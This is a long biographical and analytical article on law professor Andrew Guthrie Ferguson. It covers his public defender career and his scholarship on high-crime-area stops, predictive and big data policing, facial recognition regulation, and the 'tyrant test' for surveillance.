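# Andrew Guthrie Ferguson: from public defender to scholar of police surveillance

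## Education and seven years as a public defender in Washington, DC

Andrew Guthrie Ferguson is an American law professor who writes about juries, police surveillance and the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. He teaches at George Washington University Law School in Washington, DC. Before his academic career, he spent seven years as a public defender in the city, representing people who could not afford a lawyer. He is a different person from Andrew N. Ferguson, the lawyer who became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in January 2025.

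Ferguson received his BA from Williams College in 1994 and his law degree, summa cum laude, from the University of Pennsylvania in 2000. Straight after graduating, he worked as a law clerk, researching and drafting for Carolyn Dineen King, then chief judge of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Then, as a Prettyman Fellow at Georgetown, he taught and supervised third-year law students in the criminal justice clinic for two years, and he received a master's degree in law there in 2004, according to American University's *Andrew Ferguson*, a profile from his time on that faculty.

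He then joined the Public Defender Service for the District of Columbia (PDS), the publicly funded office that represents people in Washington who cannot afford a lawyer. According to his current faculty biography at George Washington University Law School, he defended adults and juveniles in cases ranging from misdemeanors to homicide. He was lead counsel in numerous jury trials and bench trials (decided by a judge alone), argued before the DC Court of Appeals, the District's highest local court, and rose to supervising attorney. The biography doesn't name any of the cases, but Ferguson has described a very minor one himself.

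### The man who sang in Union Station

The defendant was a homeless man in a wheelchair who sang and asked for money in Union Station, Washington's main railway terminal. Amtrak police wheeled him out, and when he came back in, they arrested him for unlawful entry, the District's version of trespass.

Judges try most misdemeanors in the United States without a jury, because the Supreme Court presumes that a crime with a maximum sentence of six months or less is too petty for the constitutional right to a jury. When the host of The Kojo Nnamdi Show, a Washington radio program, asked why this misdemeanor had gone to a jury, Ferguson said that the unlawful entry statute was then one of those that required one, and that the law had since changed.

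The defense argued that the man had a right to express himself by singing. Guerin (2013) recounts the trial in *Why Jury Duty Matters*, a review of Ferguson's book of the same name. The lawyers argued over municipal regulations and the First Amendment, and the defendant testified, smiling, happy to have an audience. The jurors deliberated for three days and split evenly, resulting in a mistrial. The client left the courthouse singing and headed back to the station.

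A mistrial leaves a case undecided, and prosecutors can usually try it again, so Ferguson does not describe this one as a victory. He was impressed by the attention his client received. The man was "used to having the world walk past him and ignore him," Ferguson said on the radio, and now a whole system of justice had stopped to consider him. Ferguson called the case formative. Lynn Leibovitz, the trial judge, was sitting next to him in the studio, and he acknowledged that she might not remember it.

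Ferguson told this story while discussing a book written to persuade people that jury duty matters. The case was the only unlawful entry case he ever took to a jury, and a skeptic could see three days of deliberation over a man singing as a waste of twelve people's time. His more general evidence came from talking to jurors after trials, which the DC Superior Court permits. They told him what it was like to have everyone in the room listen to their views. He also said he had walked past that court's jury room every day for nine years, which matches his two years in the Georgetown clinic plus seven at PDS.

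### Stops, suspicion and *Illinois v. Wardlow*

Few criminal cases reach a jury. Many depend on the outcome of a suppression hearing, where a judge decides before trial whether the police obtained their evidence lawfully and can exclude it if they did not. Ferguson's first major article came out of his work on these hearings.

The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures, and it requires probable cause for a warrant. Probable cause means solid grounds, under the circumstances, for thinking that a person has committed a crime or that a search will turn up evidence of one. It is also the usual standard for an arrest, and for most of American history it was the only standard for seizing a person, as Justice David Wecht of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court recounts in an opinion that quotes Ferguson's article several times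 (Wecht (2025), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Anthony Lewis*).

In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court approved a lower standard for brief stops and pat-downs. An officer may stop a person briefly on reasonable suspicion of a crime, and may pat them down for weapons on reasonable suspicion that they are armed and dangerous. A hunch is not enough, and the officer must be able to state specific facts that point to the particular person stopped. But the Court has since described reasonable suspicion as falling well short of 51 percent accuracy. Judges weigh all the facts together, so facts that are innocent individually can add up to reasonable suspicion.

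In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court held that police may consider the neighborhood when deciding whether they have reasonable suspicion to stop someone. Officers had driven into a part of Chicago known for heavy drug dealing. Wardlow, who was standing near a building with an opaque bag, saw them and ran. The majority accepted that being in such a place cannot justify a stop by itself, but held that unprovoked flight in a "high-crime area" gave the officers reasonable suspicion. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, thought the neighborhood might make flight less suspicious, because people in heavily policed areas have more innocent reasons to run from an officer, including a belief that contact with the police is itself dangerous.

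The majority never defined a high-crime area. In *The 'High Crime Area' Question*, Ferguson and Bernache (2008) pointed out that this left open whether such an area has boundaries, whether it changes over time, whether there are different types, and who decides. (Judging by the dates in his biographies, Ferguson was at PDS until about 2010, so he was most likely still a public defender when he and Damien Bernache wrote the article.) They found that most courts took the officer's word. They borrowed the phrase "talismanic litany" from a 1975 decision of the DC Court of Appeals, where Ferguson argued cases, and complained that the phrase "high-crime area" almost always made a judge more likely to approve the stop. As a result, people in some parts of a city had weaker Fourth Amendment protection than people in others.

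Their remedy was to make the government prove it. Police departments already had crime-mapping software that could show what happened where, so prosecutors should bring that information to the suppression hearing. A judge could then count the neighborhood against a defendant only if three conditions held:

1. The area has a higher incidence of particular criminal activity than other parts of the jurisdiction.
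2. The area is a specific place, and the evidence of crime there is recent.
3. What the officer knew about the area bears on whether the officer's reading of events there was reasonable.

Parts of this already existed in case law. A year earlier, in *United States v. Wright*, the federal appeals court for the First Circuit had said that judges would normally consider whether the area had limited boundaries, whether the evidence was recent, and whether the area's usual crime matched the suspected one. The court was content with a mix of data and police testimony, but Ferguson and Bernache wanted objective, quantifiable proof in every case. They called this kind of analysis the only way to protect individual liberty in all jurisdictions. Later critics have attacked that last claim.

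### A street stop under the test

It can be tested on the facts of *Lewis*, the Pennsylvania case in which Wecht wrote. On July 31, 2021, two Philadelphia officers on patrol, Jacob Whatley and Michael Brush, saw four or five men standing close together on the 1200 block of West Dauphin Street. Whatley saw cards in some hands and money in others. Gambling on the street violates a city ordinance. As Brush opened the car door, one of the men, Anthony Lewis, looked at him wide-eyed and ran. Brush caught him at a wooden fence in an alley. The bag Lewis had been carrying was on the other side of the fence, with a loaded gun in it. Lewis asked the trial judge to suppress the gun.

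The prosecutors would fail the comparison because they produced no figures, for gambling or anything else, comparing this block with the rest of Philadelphia. Their evidence on place and time was mixed. Brush testified that the "whole police service area" had a high crime rate, which is much too broad, and the carjackings he cited took place months after the stop. Whatley's testimony was better because he had patrolled the sector almost daily for nearly three years and saw people gambling there very frequently, although he had never made a gambling arrest on that corner. The prosecutors' strongest point is the link between knowledge and observation, since Whatley knew the area for gambling and believed he was watching people gamble.

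All three conditions must hold, so a judge applying the test would disregard the neighborhood and ask whether the other facts were enough. Those facts are that Lewis stood among apparent gamblers and ran from the police. Whatley could not recall seeing him gamble. Without the label this is a close case, which gives some indication of how much the label can affect the outcome.

### Two million stops in New York

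When Ferguson and Bernache wrote, nobody had measured how officers use the term "high-crime area". Grunwald and Fagan (2019) did so in *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas*, using records of more than two million stops that New York police made between 2007 and 2012. After each stop, the officer had to tick the reasons for it on a form with about twenty boxes, one of which was for a high-crime area. The forms also recorded the location, the suspect's characteristics and an anonymous code for the officer. Grunwald and Fagan combined the forms with crime and census figures for small areas of the city.

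They reasoned that *Wardlow* makes sense only if officers think of high-crime areas as small places, identify them fairly accurately, and catch more offenders when they cite them. They found little support for any of these assumptions. Officers ticked the high-crime-area box in 57 percent of stops, more often than any other reason. In 98 percent of census block groups, which average a twentieth of a square mile, they ticked it in at least 30 percent of stops, so almost every part of New York was labeled a high-crime area at some point. Crime rates across whole police precincts, about four square miles each, often predicted use of the box better than nearby crime rates did.

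Grunwald and Fagan found that crime rates barely predicted whether an officer called an area high-crime. They tried rates over different distances, periods and types of offense, and their best models explained 1 percent of the variation. Race explained more. Moving a stop from a place with virtually no Black residents to one where every resident was Black raised the chance that an officer would use the label by more than moving it from the safest area in the city to the most dangerous. Much also depended on the officer. Within the same parts of the city, roughly a quarter of officers used the label in just 25 percent of stops, while another 40 percent used it in more than three-quarters.

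With the other stated reasons for a stop held constant, stops with the "high-crime area" box ticked led to arrests and weapons less often than other stops, and to other contraband at the same rate. If officers knew things about a block that crime statistics miss, those stops should have succeeded more often. Grunwald and Fagan suspect that officers tick the box when the rest of their case is weak.

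The study has limits. Officers completed the forms afterward and may have been rationalizing, and the data cover only people the police stopped. New York in those years was also an extreme case, with officers under heavy pressure to make stops. Fagan had been an expert witness for the plaintiffs who sued the city over the stops, and Ferguson was among the colleagues who commented on the article before publication. The 1 percent figure is still strong evidence for the 2008 complaint that courts should not take the label on trust. It is weaker evidence for the proposed remedy, because nobody has tested whether officers would adjust if judges demanded data.

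### The argument in the courts, 2025 and 2026

Lewis's lawyers asked the Pennsylvania Supreme Court for a mandatory test much like Ferguson and Bernache's, requiring recent, verifiable crime data for a defined area and a match between the area's crime and the suspected crime. The court refused on September 25, 2025. Justice Kevin Dougherty, writing for the majority (Dougherty (2025), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Anthony Lewis*), objected mainly on the practical ground that officers decide in seconds and do not carry crime tables. A court must judge a stop by what the officer knew at that moment, so statistics a prosecutor compiles later are irrelevant unless the officer already knew them.

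Lewis answered that a police department could use its own data to designate areas in advance and tell its officers. That would solve the timing problem but would not address Dougherty's other point, that records can be a poor measure of crime. Prostitution arrests in Philadelphia fell from 252 in 2017 to 29 in 2024, but the district attorney had announced in 2018 that he would decline most such charges, so the drop doesn't show that prostitution fell as steeply. Maps of reported crime likewise undercount offenses that people rarely report, such as street gambling. The Defender Association of Philadelphia raised the opposite concern in its brief, that police concentrate on Black and Hispanic neighborhoods, make more arrests there, and then cite those arrests as proof that the neighborhoods are high in crime. A rule requiring data would not prevent this if the data are arrests.

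Writing for the majority, Dougherty conceded that some officers recite the phrase routinely and held that reciting it never proves anything. Dougherty also listed what judges may consider, including the size of the area, how recent the information is, the type of crime and any data the officer knew. Most of the 2008 test appears in this list, but only as optional factors. Whatley's testimony was enough to keep the gun in evidence, though Brush's would have been too vague on its own.

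Justice Christine Donohue (2025), dissenting in the same case, would have required objective data and excluded the gun from evidence. She also stated the requirement of a link more precisely than Ferguson and Bernache had. She argued that a neighborhood's reputation helps only when it clarifies something ambiguous, such as a woman walking away from a wall with a can of spray paint in a district with a serious graffiti problem. Whatley had already seen men gambling, so knowing that others often gambled nearby gave him no further information about Lewis.

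Wecht would have gone further and dropped the factor altogether, although he thought the men's conduct alone made the stop lawful. He accepted Ferguson and Bernache's account of the problem but not their solution. He wrote that everyone inside a high-crime area loses some protection because of what their neighbors do, however carefully a court draws the boundary. This is the hardest objection to the 2008 proposal, because even a label made accurate by better data describes the area rather than the person stopped. Dougherty replied that location plainly changes what a sensible observer would conclude, since a hand-to-hand exchange looks different on a corner known for heroin sales. Both points are right, but the two disagree over whether higher odds of crime, shared by everyone on the block, can count as suspicion of one individual.

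Wecht predicted that the *Lewis* decision would change no outcomes. In March 2026 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (2026) did at least send another high-crime finding back to a lower court to reconsider in light of *Lewis*. In May Wecht was still critical of the factor, calling it a "legal fiction" (Wecht (2026), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Jamar Foster*). The court had also agreed to decide, in *Commonwealth v. Shivers*, whether the state constitution permits a stop based solely on flight in a high-crime area. Casemine's *Pennsylvania Case Commentaries* (2026) presents the result as a ruling about waiver, under which a defendant has to raise that argument at the suppression hearing.

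The US Supreme Court has made mandatory tests harder to defend, in a case from the courts where Ferguson used to practice. An officer in Washington had stopped a driver late at night after a radio call about a suspicious vehicle and after two passengers ran from the car. The DC Court of Appeals disregarded the call and the passengers' flight, then found that the remaining facts were not enough to justify the stop, as the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) recounted in *District of Columbia v. R.W.* The justices reversed, holding that judges must weigh all the circumstances together and may not exclude some beforehand, according to Law360's *Justice Jackson Faults Quick Reversal In DC Stop Case*. The neighborhood was not among the disputed facts, but the 2008 test also excludes a fact until it meets certain conditions, and a prosecutor would now cite *R.W.* against it.

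Scholars have begun to examine judges as well as officers. Keene's 2026 article *(Mis)judging Suspicion* opens with a 2021 ruling from the Fifth Circuit, where Ferguson had clerked two decades earlier. An officer had watched two men in a parked car outside an open convenience store for ten to fifteen seconds before at least five police vehicles boxed them in. The majority upheld the stop, stressing the area's high crime and describing the men as "dawdling" and parked where they might be casing the store. The officer had not testified that where they parked was suspicious. A crime map could have confirmed or corrected the judges' beliefs about the neighborhood, but not their interpretation of the parked car.

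## UDC: a book for jurors and a book on big data policing

Ferguson left the public defender's office in 2010 to become an assistant professor at the University of the District of Columbia (UDC) David A. Clarke School of Law. In 2015 the school gave him tenure and made him a full professor. Students voted him Professor of the Year at least three times. In 2016 he received a university-wide commendation for teaching and service, according to his Legal Talk Network profile.

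He left UDC for American University, first as a visiting professor in 2019–20 and then as a tenured faculty member from fall 2020, according to American University Washington College of Law's *AUWCL Announces New Academic Dean Appointments, Welcomes New Faculty for Fall 2020* (2020). His first two books for general readers, one on juries and one on police data, date from his time at UDC.

### Jury duty as practice

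New York University Press published Ferguson's *Why Jury Duty Matters: A Citizen's Guide to Constitutional Action* in 2012 or 2013. Ferguson gives the year as 2013, while *New book*, a review of his later work reprinted on a Fourth Amendment blog, gives 2012. He wrote it for people who have just received a jury summons. About 30 million Americans get one each year and most of them dread it, he wrote in *Jury Duty is Constitution Duty* (2013), a summary for the American Constitution Society, a lawyers' group. Nobody trains them for the job, although they may have to decide whether someone goes to prison.

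His argument starts from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who toured the United States in the 1830s and compared juries to free public schools that are always open. Ferguson argues that a trial teaches constitutional principles by making jurors act on them. They participate because the law requires them to appear, and they deliberate because they must settle a hard question with strangers. On The Kojo Nnamdi Show, he explained that jurors also practice equality, since courts must draw them from a fair cross-section of the community, and a judge serving as a juror has the same single vote as someone who never finished high school.

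The equality part of the argument depends on who turns up for jury duty. Ferguson served on the Jury Project Committee of the Council for Court Excellence, a Washington group that works to improve the courts. The Council's *Diane Rehm Show Features CCE Jury Project Members* reports that only about 22 percent of the District's summonses were getting a response when he and two other members discussed jury service on The Diane Rehm Show, a national radio program. Some of the people who didn't respond had probably moved, since Judge Lynn Leibovitz said on the Nnamdi program that the court loses track of people because the city's population is so mobile. Still, if nearly four in five summonses go unanswered, the people who serve may not be very representative of the city, and most of the others never learn what jury service is supposed to teach.

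In February 2014, D.C. Superior Court began showing jurors *We the People: A Call to Duty*, a video that Ferguson narrates, according to the court's announcement, *Superior Court Releases New Juror Orientation Video* (2014). The Associated Press (2014) reported that the video runs for about 23 minutes, includes clips from *12 Angry Men* and *A Time to Kill*, and replaced a narrated slide presentation. By the time of the Legal Talk Network profile, more than 30,000 people a year were watching it.

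### Forecasts as tips

Ferguson's other subject in these years was predictive policing, the use of past crime data to forecast where crimes will occur or who will be involved in them. In 2011 police in Santa Cruz, California, began using software that drew on about eight years of car and home burglary records to give officers a daily list of places to patrol. Los Angeles police tried software from the same group of researchers, which marked 500-by-500-foot areas on a map.

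In *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion* (2012), Ferguson considered whether a forecast gives an officer more reason to stop someone seen inside one of those boxes. He argued that Fourth Amendment law already relies on predictions. A judge who signs a search warrant is predicting that evidence will be in a certain place, and an officer who stops someone may be predicting that the person is about to commit a crime. Courts already had rules for informants' tips, drug-courier profiles and high-crime areas, and Ferguson expected them to treat a forecast in much the same way, as a tip from a computer or as a very small high-crime area.

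A forecast alone would never be enough. The officer would also have to see something that fitted the forecast crime, such as a person carrying a screwdriver where the software predicted car thefts. But the forecast would count as a "plus factor", and Ferguson thought police in a forecast area might need to see less than elsewhere.

This is in tension with his 2008 article on high-crime areas. He and Damien Bernache wanted prosecutors to prove that an area was high-crime with recent data about a specific place and a relevant crime. A forecast box comes close to meeting that test, and software can produce a new one every morning, so a requirement meant to make stops harder to justify could make them easier to justify.

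Ferguson's opening example doesn't clearly show a forecast helping to justify a stop. Officers staking out a parking garage that the software had flagged for car thefts arrested two women who had been peering into car windows. One had an outstanding arrest warrant and the other was carrying drugs. Ferguson accepted that peering into cars in a garage might justify a stop without any forecast. In a footnote, he also cited a Santa Cruz Weekly article arguing that officers first stopped the women for breaking a local rule on trespassing in parking lots. If so, the forecast brought the officers to the garage but was not part of the legal grounds for the stop.

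In *Nuance, Technology, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), Fabio Arcila, a law professor at Touro, agreed that courts would probably do what Ferguson expected but argued that they should not. He thought police could use forecasts to decide where to watch, but judges should disregard them when deciding whether an officer had enough suspicion. Ordinary suspicion is based on what a particular person has said or done, while a forecast is about what may happen in a place, so Arcila thought an officer relying on one should have to observe more, not less. He also noted that *Terry v. Ohio* allows stops for crimes that have happened or are imminent, so a court would have to decide whether a crime forecast to occur within three weeks, three days or three hours is imminent.

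Ferguson returned to the question in *The Legal Risks of Big Data Policing* (2018), an article for criminal lawyers. He still thought a forecast would naturally affect reasonable suspicion, but now asked what happens if nobody can check the algorithm. A faulty forecast could then change people's constitutional protection in parts of a city without anyone knowing. That answers only part of Arcila's objection, which also applies to accurate forecasts, because correctly predicting where cars will be stolen tomorrow doesn't identify the thief.

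### One stop, with and without a database

Unlike a map, a database can supply facts about a named person. In *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion* (2015), Ferguson called reasonable suspicion a "small data" doctrine. Judges developed it mostly in cases where an officer saw a stranger and knew nothing about them, so the specific facts the law requires had to come from the stranger's conduct. An officer with facial recognition and linked databases can identify the stranger and then learn much more about them.

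Ferguson tested this on the facts of *Terry* itself. In 1963 Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective, watched John Terry and his companions outside a store. He did not know them and could judge them only by what they did, mainly pacing back and forth and looking in. The Supreme Court held that this was enough.

Ferguson then imagines McFadden with a modern system that identifies Terry's face and shows several arrests, a couple of convictions, a drug addiction, and a link to Billy Cox, a violent local gangster. Ferguson notes that all of this was true of Terry, but the real McFadden knew none of it. He thinks these facts might not justify a stop by themselves, but that together with the pacing they make reasonable suspicion easier to find and probably more reliable. Camera footage could show whether Terry had arrived with a getaway driver or had spent the morning on ordinary errands, so the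 data might also clear him. Commercial records could show that he was in debt or had just bought a ski mask.

In that example the database only strengthens a case that McFadden already had. In a harder example, the suspect does nothing suspicious. Police are investigating a series of robberies when a patrol car's camera picks up a man on the street and the software recognizes him. The screen shows his robbery convictions and his associates, who are also involved in robberies. License plate records link him to pawnshop visits soon after earlier robberies. An officer without the system would see a man walking and have no grounds to stop him. Ferguson wrote that the system gives police individualized suspicion of someone "not doing anything overtly criminal".

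Requiring specific facts about a specific person used to protect people an officer didn't know, because such facts were hard to get. When a quick search can produce them, the officer can use them to meet the requirement and justify the stop. Unlike pacing outside a store, a criminal record also stays with a person everywhere. Someone with robbery convictions could attract suspicion on any street where robberies have occurred, just as everyone on a block does once an officer calls it a high-crime area.

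Ferguson found few legal barriers to collecting the data. Courts generally held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a bank or a phone company. Some statutes restricted direct access to such records, but police could get them from commercial data brokers instead.

He did not want to ban these searches. He thought they could improve accuracy and turn up evidence that clears people, but he also saw risks in bad data, false positives and a shift of power toward the police. His remedies, which he called tentative, included statistical analysis, precision about place and time, and limits on "link analysis", which means drawing inferences from a person's connections. The demand for precision comes directly from the 2008 article. Limiting link analysis would presumably give less weight to Terry's association with Cox.

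### Chicago's heat list and Santa Cruz's boxes

*The Rise of Big Data Policing* (2017), also from New York University Press, brought these arguments to general readers. "Big data policing" is Ferguson's name for policing that relies on large linked datasets, prediction and surveillance technology. The book examines in turn whom the police watch, where, when and how.

Its main example of prediction about people is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, better known as the "heat list". Ferguson (2017) explains in *Beyond Data-Driven Policing*, an excerpt from the book, that Miles Wernick of the Illinois Institute of Technology designed the algorithm, which used 11 variables to score people from 1 to 500 on their risk of shooting someone or getting shot. The police kept the formula secret, though the variables reportedly included arrests, parole status and gang membership. A senior officer, a social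 worker and someone from the community, perhaps a football coach, visited some people on the list at home. They delivered a letter setting out what the police knew about the person and what sentence might follow any further violence.

Ferguson called the algorithm "tragically accurate". Over Mother's Day weekend in 2016, 80 percent of the 51 people shot in Chicago were on the list, and over Memorial Day it was 78 percent of 64. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because they leave out how many people on the list were never involved in a shooting. A long enough list would contain most victims even if its scores were poor. Ferguson instead questioned whether the formula could separate people likely to shoot from people likely to get shot, who need different responses. Shootings in Chicago rose in 2016 despite the algorithm. He wrote that without money for social services, it "just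 became a targeting mechanism for police".

Chicago stopped using the list in November 2019, and the city's inspector general published a critical review in January 2020. Los Angeles had similar trouble with a database of "chronic offenders". Its inspector general found in 2019 that the database included people already in custody and that almost 30 percent of entries had no recorded updates. Ferguson later included these findings in a slide presentation for the National Academies.

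He contrasted Chicago with New Orleans, where the data company Palantir helped the mayor's office identify the 2,916 people at the highest risk of being killed. The city then funded mediators, job training and mental health programs. It also repaired streetlights and indicted 110 gang members. Homicides fell 21.9 percent from 2011 to 2014, a better result than in comparable cities such as Baltimore and St. Louis. Ferguson credited the broad approach, but New Orleans ran 29 programs at once, so it's unclear how much the predictions contributed to the drop.

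PredPol, the commercial version of the Santa Cruz software, was the leading product for predicting where crime would happen, and almost 60 departments were using it by 2015. In *Policing Predictive Policing* (2017), a law review article from the same year as the book, Ferguson traced how predictive policing had spread. Departments first used it for burglaries and car thefts, where researchers had good evidence that crimes cluster in predictable ways. They then applied it to shootings, and later to individuals, without equivalent research. Ferguson's early work had been fairly hopeful. The abstract of his 2012 article called the first results "strikingly successful", although its footnotes describe them as preliminary and give a police spokesman's estimate that property crime had fallen by 4 to 11 percent. Los Angeles police gave up PredPol in April 2020, and the Santa Cruz city council banned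 predictive policing two months later.

### Black, blue and bright data

"Black data", one of Ferguson's three terms for police data, describes problems he saw in nearly all of it. In an interview for Apolitical's *Big data can help the public keep an eye on the police*, he said that the algorithms are often secret, that the records behind them carry the racial bias of the officers who made them, and that lawmakers wrote the existing rules for a time when police had far less information. The term is risky because it uses "black" for secrecy and distortion as well as for race, but Ferguson chose it to keep race in view when companies were selling the technology as neutral.

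"Blue data" is information about the police themselves. Patrol cars have GPS and officers wear cameras, so a department could study where its officers go, whom they stop and how they speak to people. Ferguson wanted departments to use these records for training and accountability, and said officers resisted this because, like everyone else, they do not want to be watched.

"Bright data" means using the same information to find remedies other than policing. If crime concentrates on one block, the city might fix it up, and if a young man is at risk, the city might send a social worker. Ferguson said he once joked that the problem with predictive policing was the policing, not the prediction.

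*Policing Predictive Policing* also lists nine issues he wanted departments to settle before they bought anything: data, methodology, social science, transparency, accountability, practical implementation, administration, vision and security. On data, a department has to admit that its records contain errors and have a way to catch and correct them. On methodology, it has to know the error rate and whether a model that works for one kind of crime or place works for another. Chicago's formula would have failed on transparency at the start because it was secret.

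Ferguson also raised questions that concern the public more than the software, such as whether cameras should cover medical clinics, churches and mosques, who owns the data, and what happens to it if the company goes bankrupt. He complained that start-ups had been pitching directly to police chiefs who did not ask these questions. He expected much to depend on the city lawyer who drafts the contract, and he pointed to Seattle, Oakland, Boston and Berkeley, where residents had demanded public oversight of new police technology.

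### The award and the critics

The book won the 2018 PROSE Award in Law and Legal Studies (PROSE Awards, *2018 Winners*, 2018). The Association of American Publishers gives these prizes for scholarly publishing.

Reviewers in academic journals praised the book's clarity but found gaps. Ivan Shmatko, a sociologist at the University of Alberta, objected that Ferguson had done no empirical research of his own. In his review, *Ferguson, Andrew Guthrie. The Rise of Big Data Policing* (2020), Shmatko wrote that the book moves quickly from city to city and too often describes how designers meant a tool to work rather than how officers use it. The Chicago chapter partly supports this criticism, since its account of the algorithm comes largely from police descriptions. Shmatko acknowledged that few field studies existed. Ferguson had been open about this limit since 2012, when he left the question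 of whether forecasts work to "future projects". For daily police practice, he drew on the work of others, especially the sociologist Sarah Brayne, who studied the Los Angeles police.

Jessica Hatrick (2019), of the University of Southern California, made a political criticism in *Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, The Rise of Big Data Policing*, pointing out that the book describes racism in policing as structural and traces American police back to slave patrols, yet never considers abolishing the police. The chapter on bright data comes closest to a reply. Ferguson calls its approach "agnostic" about the role of the police, and he told Apolitical that not every problem needs a police response. Giving the police less to do is well short of abolition, though, and the idea of blue data assumes that the police are worth improving. Bright data would also leave much surveillance in place, because a city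 needs detailed records about people at risk whether it sends them an officer or a social worker. Ferguson raises that privacy problem himself, as Hatrick acknowledges.

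## American University: facial recognition, the tyrant test and AI-written police reports

Ferguson moved to American University Washington College of Law in 2019, at first as a visiting professor. Bepress, a site that hosts academic work, lists him under that title. He taught criminal law, criminal procedure, evidence, and a seminar on police surveillance technology, privacy and civil rights.

In 2020 New York University Press published *The Law of Law School*, a guide for first-year students that Ferguson wrote with Jonathan Newton (GW Law, *Ferguson, Andrew*, 2025). Like his jury book, it is for people about to enter a legal institution for the first time.

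By then he was well known in his field. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts model rules and principles, elected him a member, and he advised its project on principles for policing. He was also a technology fellow at the Policing Project at New York University School of Law. American University reported that the Leiter rankings of law faculties placed him 11th among the most cited scholars in criminal law and procedure for 2016–2020.

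### Which face searches to ban

On May 22, 2019, Ferguson testified before the House Committee on Oversight and Reform about facial recognition, software that compares an image of a face with stored images to verify or find an identity. He was still a professor at UDC and also held fellowships at Harvard Law School and NYU. His main request was that Congress legislate instead of waiting for the courts (Ferguson 2019, *Written Testimony of Professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson*).

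Ferguson chose examples that would worry both political parties. Police could put a camera outside a gun store and identify every customer. They could put one outside a legal aid office or an emergency room, and undocumented immigrants would stay away. Once police had a face on file, any camera with the right software could find that person elsewhere in the city.

Courts would struggle with this because of how they define a search. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), they have asked whether the government violated a reasonable expectation of privacy. In 1973 the Supreme Court wrote that nobody can reasonably expect "that his face will be a mystery to the world". On that view, police who look at a face in public, photograph it and compare it with other photographs have not searched anyone, so they need no warrant.

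But in *United States v. Jones* (2012), five Supreme Court justices thought that tracking a car by GPS for 28 days violated a reasonable expectation of privacy. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Court required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it generally required one for the location records that phone companies keep. Ferguson co-wrote a law professors' brief supporting Carpenter.

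From these cases he roughly predicted that the justices would be more likely to object to a technology if it tracked people, combined small facts into a detailed picture, stored the results permanently, operated without any particular suspicion, or watched everyone at once. A citywide system that names every passerby does all of these, and he expected the Court to strike it down. Comparing one suspect's photograph with a set of mugshots reveals a name but no movements, so he expected the Court to allow it without a warrant. For uses between these two, the outcome might depend on how many cameras a city has and how long it keeps the footage, and nobody would know until the justices took a case.

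Ferguson gave a further reason for doubting the courts in *Facial Recognition and the Fourth Amendment*, published in the *Minnesota Law Review* in 2021. He pointed out that existing doctrine mostly overlooks error and bias. The reasonable suspicion standard leaves officers plenty of room to be wrong, judges often admit evidence despite a careless police mistake, and an officer's racial motive does not by itself make a stop unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment. An engineer who designed a system to meet those rules could build one that was wrong 80 percent of the time. Ferguson thought judges might be less forgiving of an error designed into a system than of one officer's mistake, but he did not want to rely on it.

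His proposals changed between the testimony and the article:

| Police use | 2019 testimony | 2021 article |
|---|---|---|
| Face surveillance: scanning crowds or image collections with no particular suspect | Ban | Ban |
| Face tracking: looking for one suspect in live or stored camera footage | Wiretap-style warrant | Ban, with a wiretap-style warrant as a fallback |
| Face identification: comparing a suspect's photograph with mugshots or driver's license photographs | Wiretap-style warrant | Ordinary probable-cause warrant, for serious felonies only |
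| Face verification: checking that a person matches an identity document | No separate rule | Ban, except at international borders |

To get a wiretap-style warrant, police would need probable cause and would also have to show that they had no other way to identify the person, explain why the face was likely to be in the images they wanted to search, and limit what they kept about everyone else. Both versions of the ban on face surveillance allow exceptions for emergencies and for purposes other than law enforcement, such as finding a lost child.

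Ferguson became stricter about tracking because a camera network can find one suspect only by scanning everybody, and a later legislature could remove the limits once the network existed. He wrote that he would "vote to ban" such tracking. He became slightly less strict about ordinary photograph matching.

The warrant for photograph matching is the weakest part of the scheme. Ferguson says it would be easy to get, since police in serious cases usually know that a crime has occurred and have a picture of the suspect. The judge would decide whether there was good reason to run the search, but the serious mistakes happen afterward, when an analyst picks one person from the twenty to fifty candidates a search can return.

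*The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) also recommends a warrant and cites the case of Trevis Williams, whom New York police wrongly arrested for flashing a woman. Williams was eight inches taller than the culprit and had been twelve miles away. Ferguson's rule would probably have prevented the facial recognition search, but only because flashing is unlikely to count as a serious felony. If the crime had been an armed robbery, a judge could have signed the warrant and police could still have arrested the wrong man. Ferguson's other demands matter more in such cases. He wanted independent testers to measure a system's error rates, including by race and gender, before police could use it. He also wanted prosecutors to give the defense the near matches that the analyst rejected.

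Federal agencies have meanwhile expanded their use of facial recognition. According to *How to Apply the 'Tyrant Test' to Technology* (Hendrix, 2026), the Department of Homeland Security published a list in January 2026 of more than 200 uses of AI, at least 23 of which involve facial recognition or another form of biometric identification. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using facial recognition to confirm people's identities, a use Ferguson would have limited to the border.

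### Assuming the worst of whoever is in charge

Ferguson's facial recognition proposals address a single technology. In *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test* (2021), he looked for a starting point that would work for all surveillance technologies. The article appeared in the *Georgetown Law Journal* in December 2021, according to American University's *Techs and Balances*.

Ferguson's tyrant test is a proposal to judge a surveillance power by assuming that a tyrant will control it. A technology passes only if its supporters can show that working checks on its misuse are already in place. Ferguson meant the test as guidance for legislators and the public, not as a rule for judges. He took the idea from the generation that wrote the Fourth Amendment. British officials had searched colonists' homes under general warrants, which were often legal and gave them almost unlimited discretion, so the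 founders assumed that their own future governments would abuse search powers too.

He contrasts this attitude with three others:

- **Trust.** Police buy what they think they need and write their own rules. Ferguson considers this the American default and blames it for the troubled data programs in Chicago and Los Angeles.
- **Trap.** Any new power will end up being used against Black people and the poor, so police should not get it. Ferguson takes this history seriously but thinks a complete ban goes too far.
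- **Technocratic.** Experts draft policies, require audits and publish reports. Ferguson wants all of these, but argues that rules without remedies are "only paper promises".

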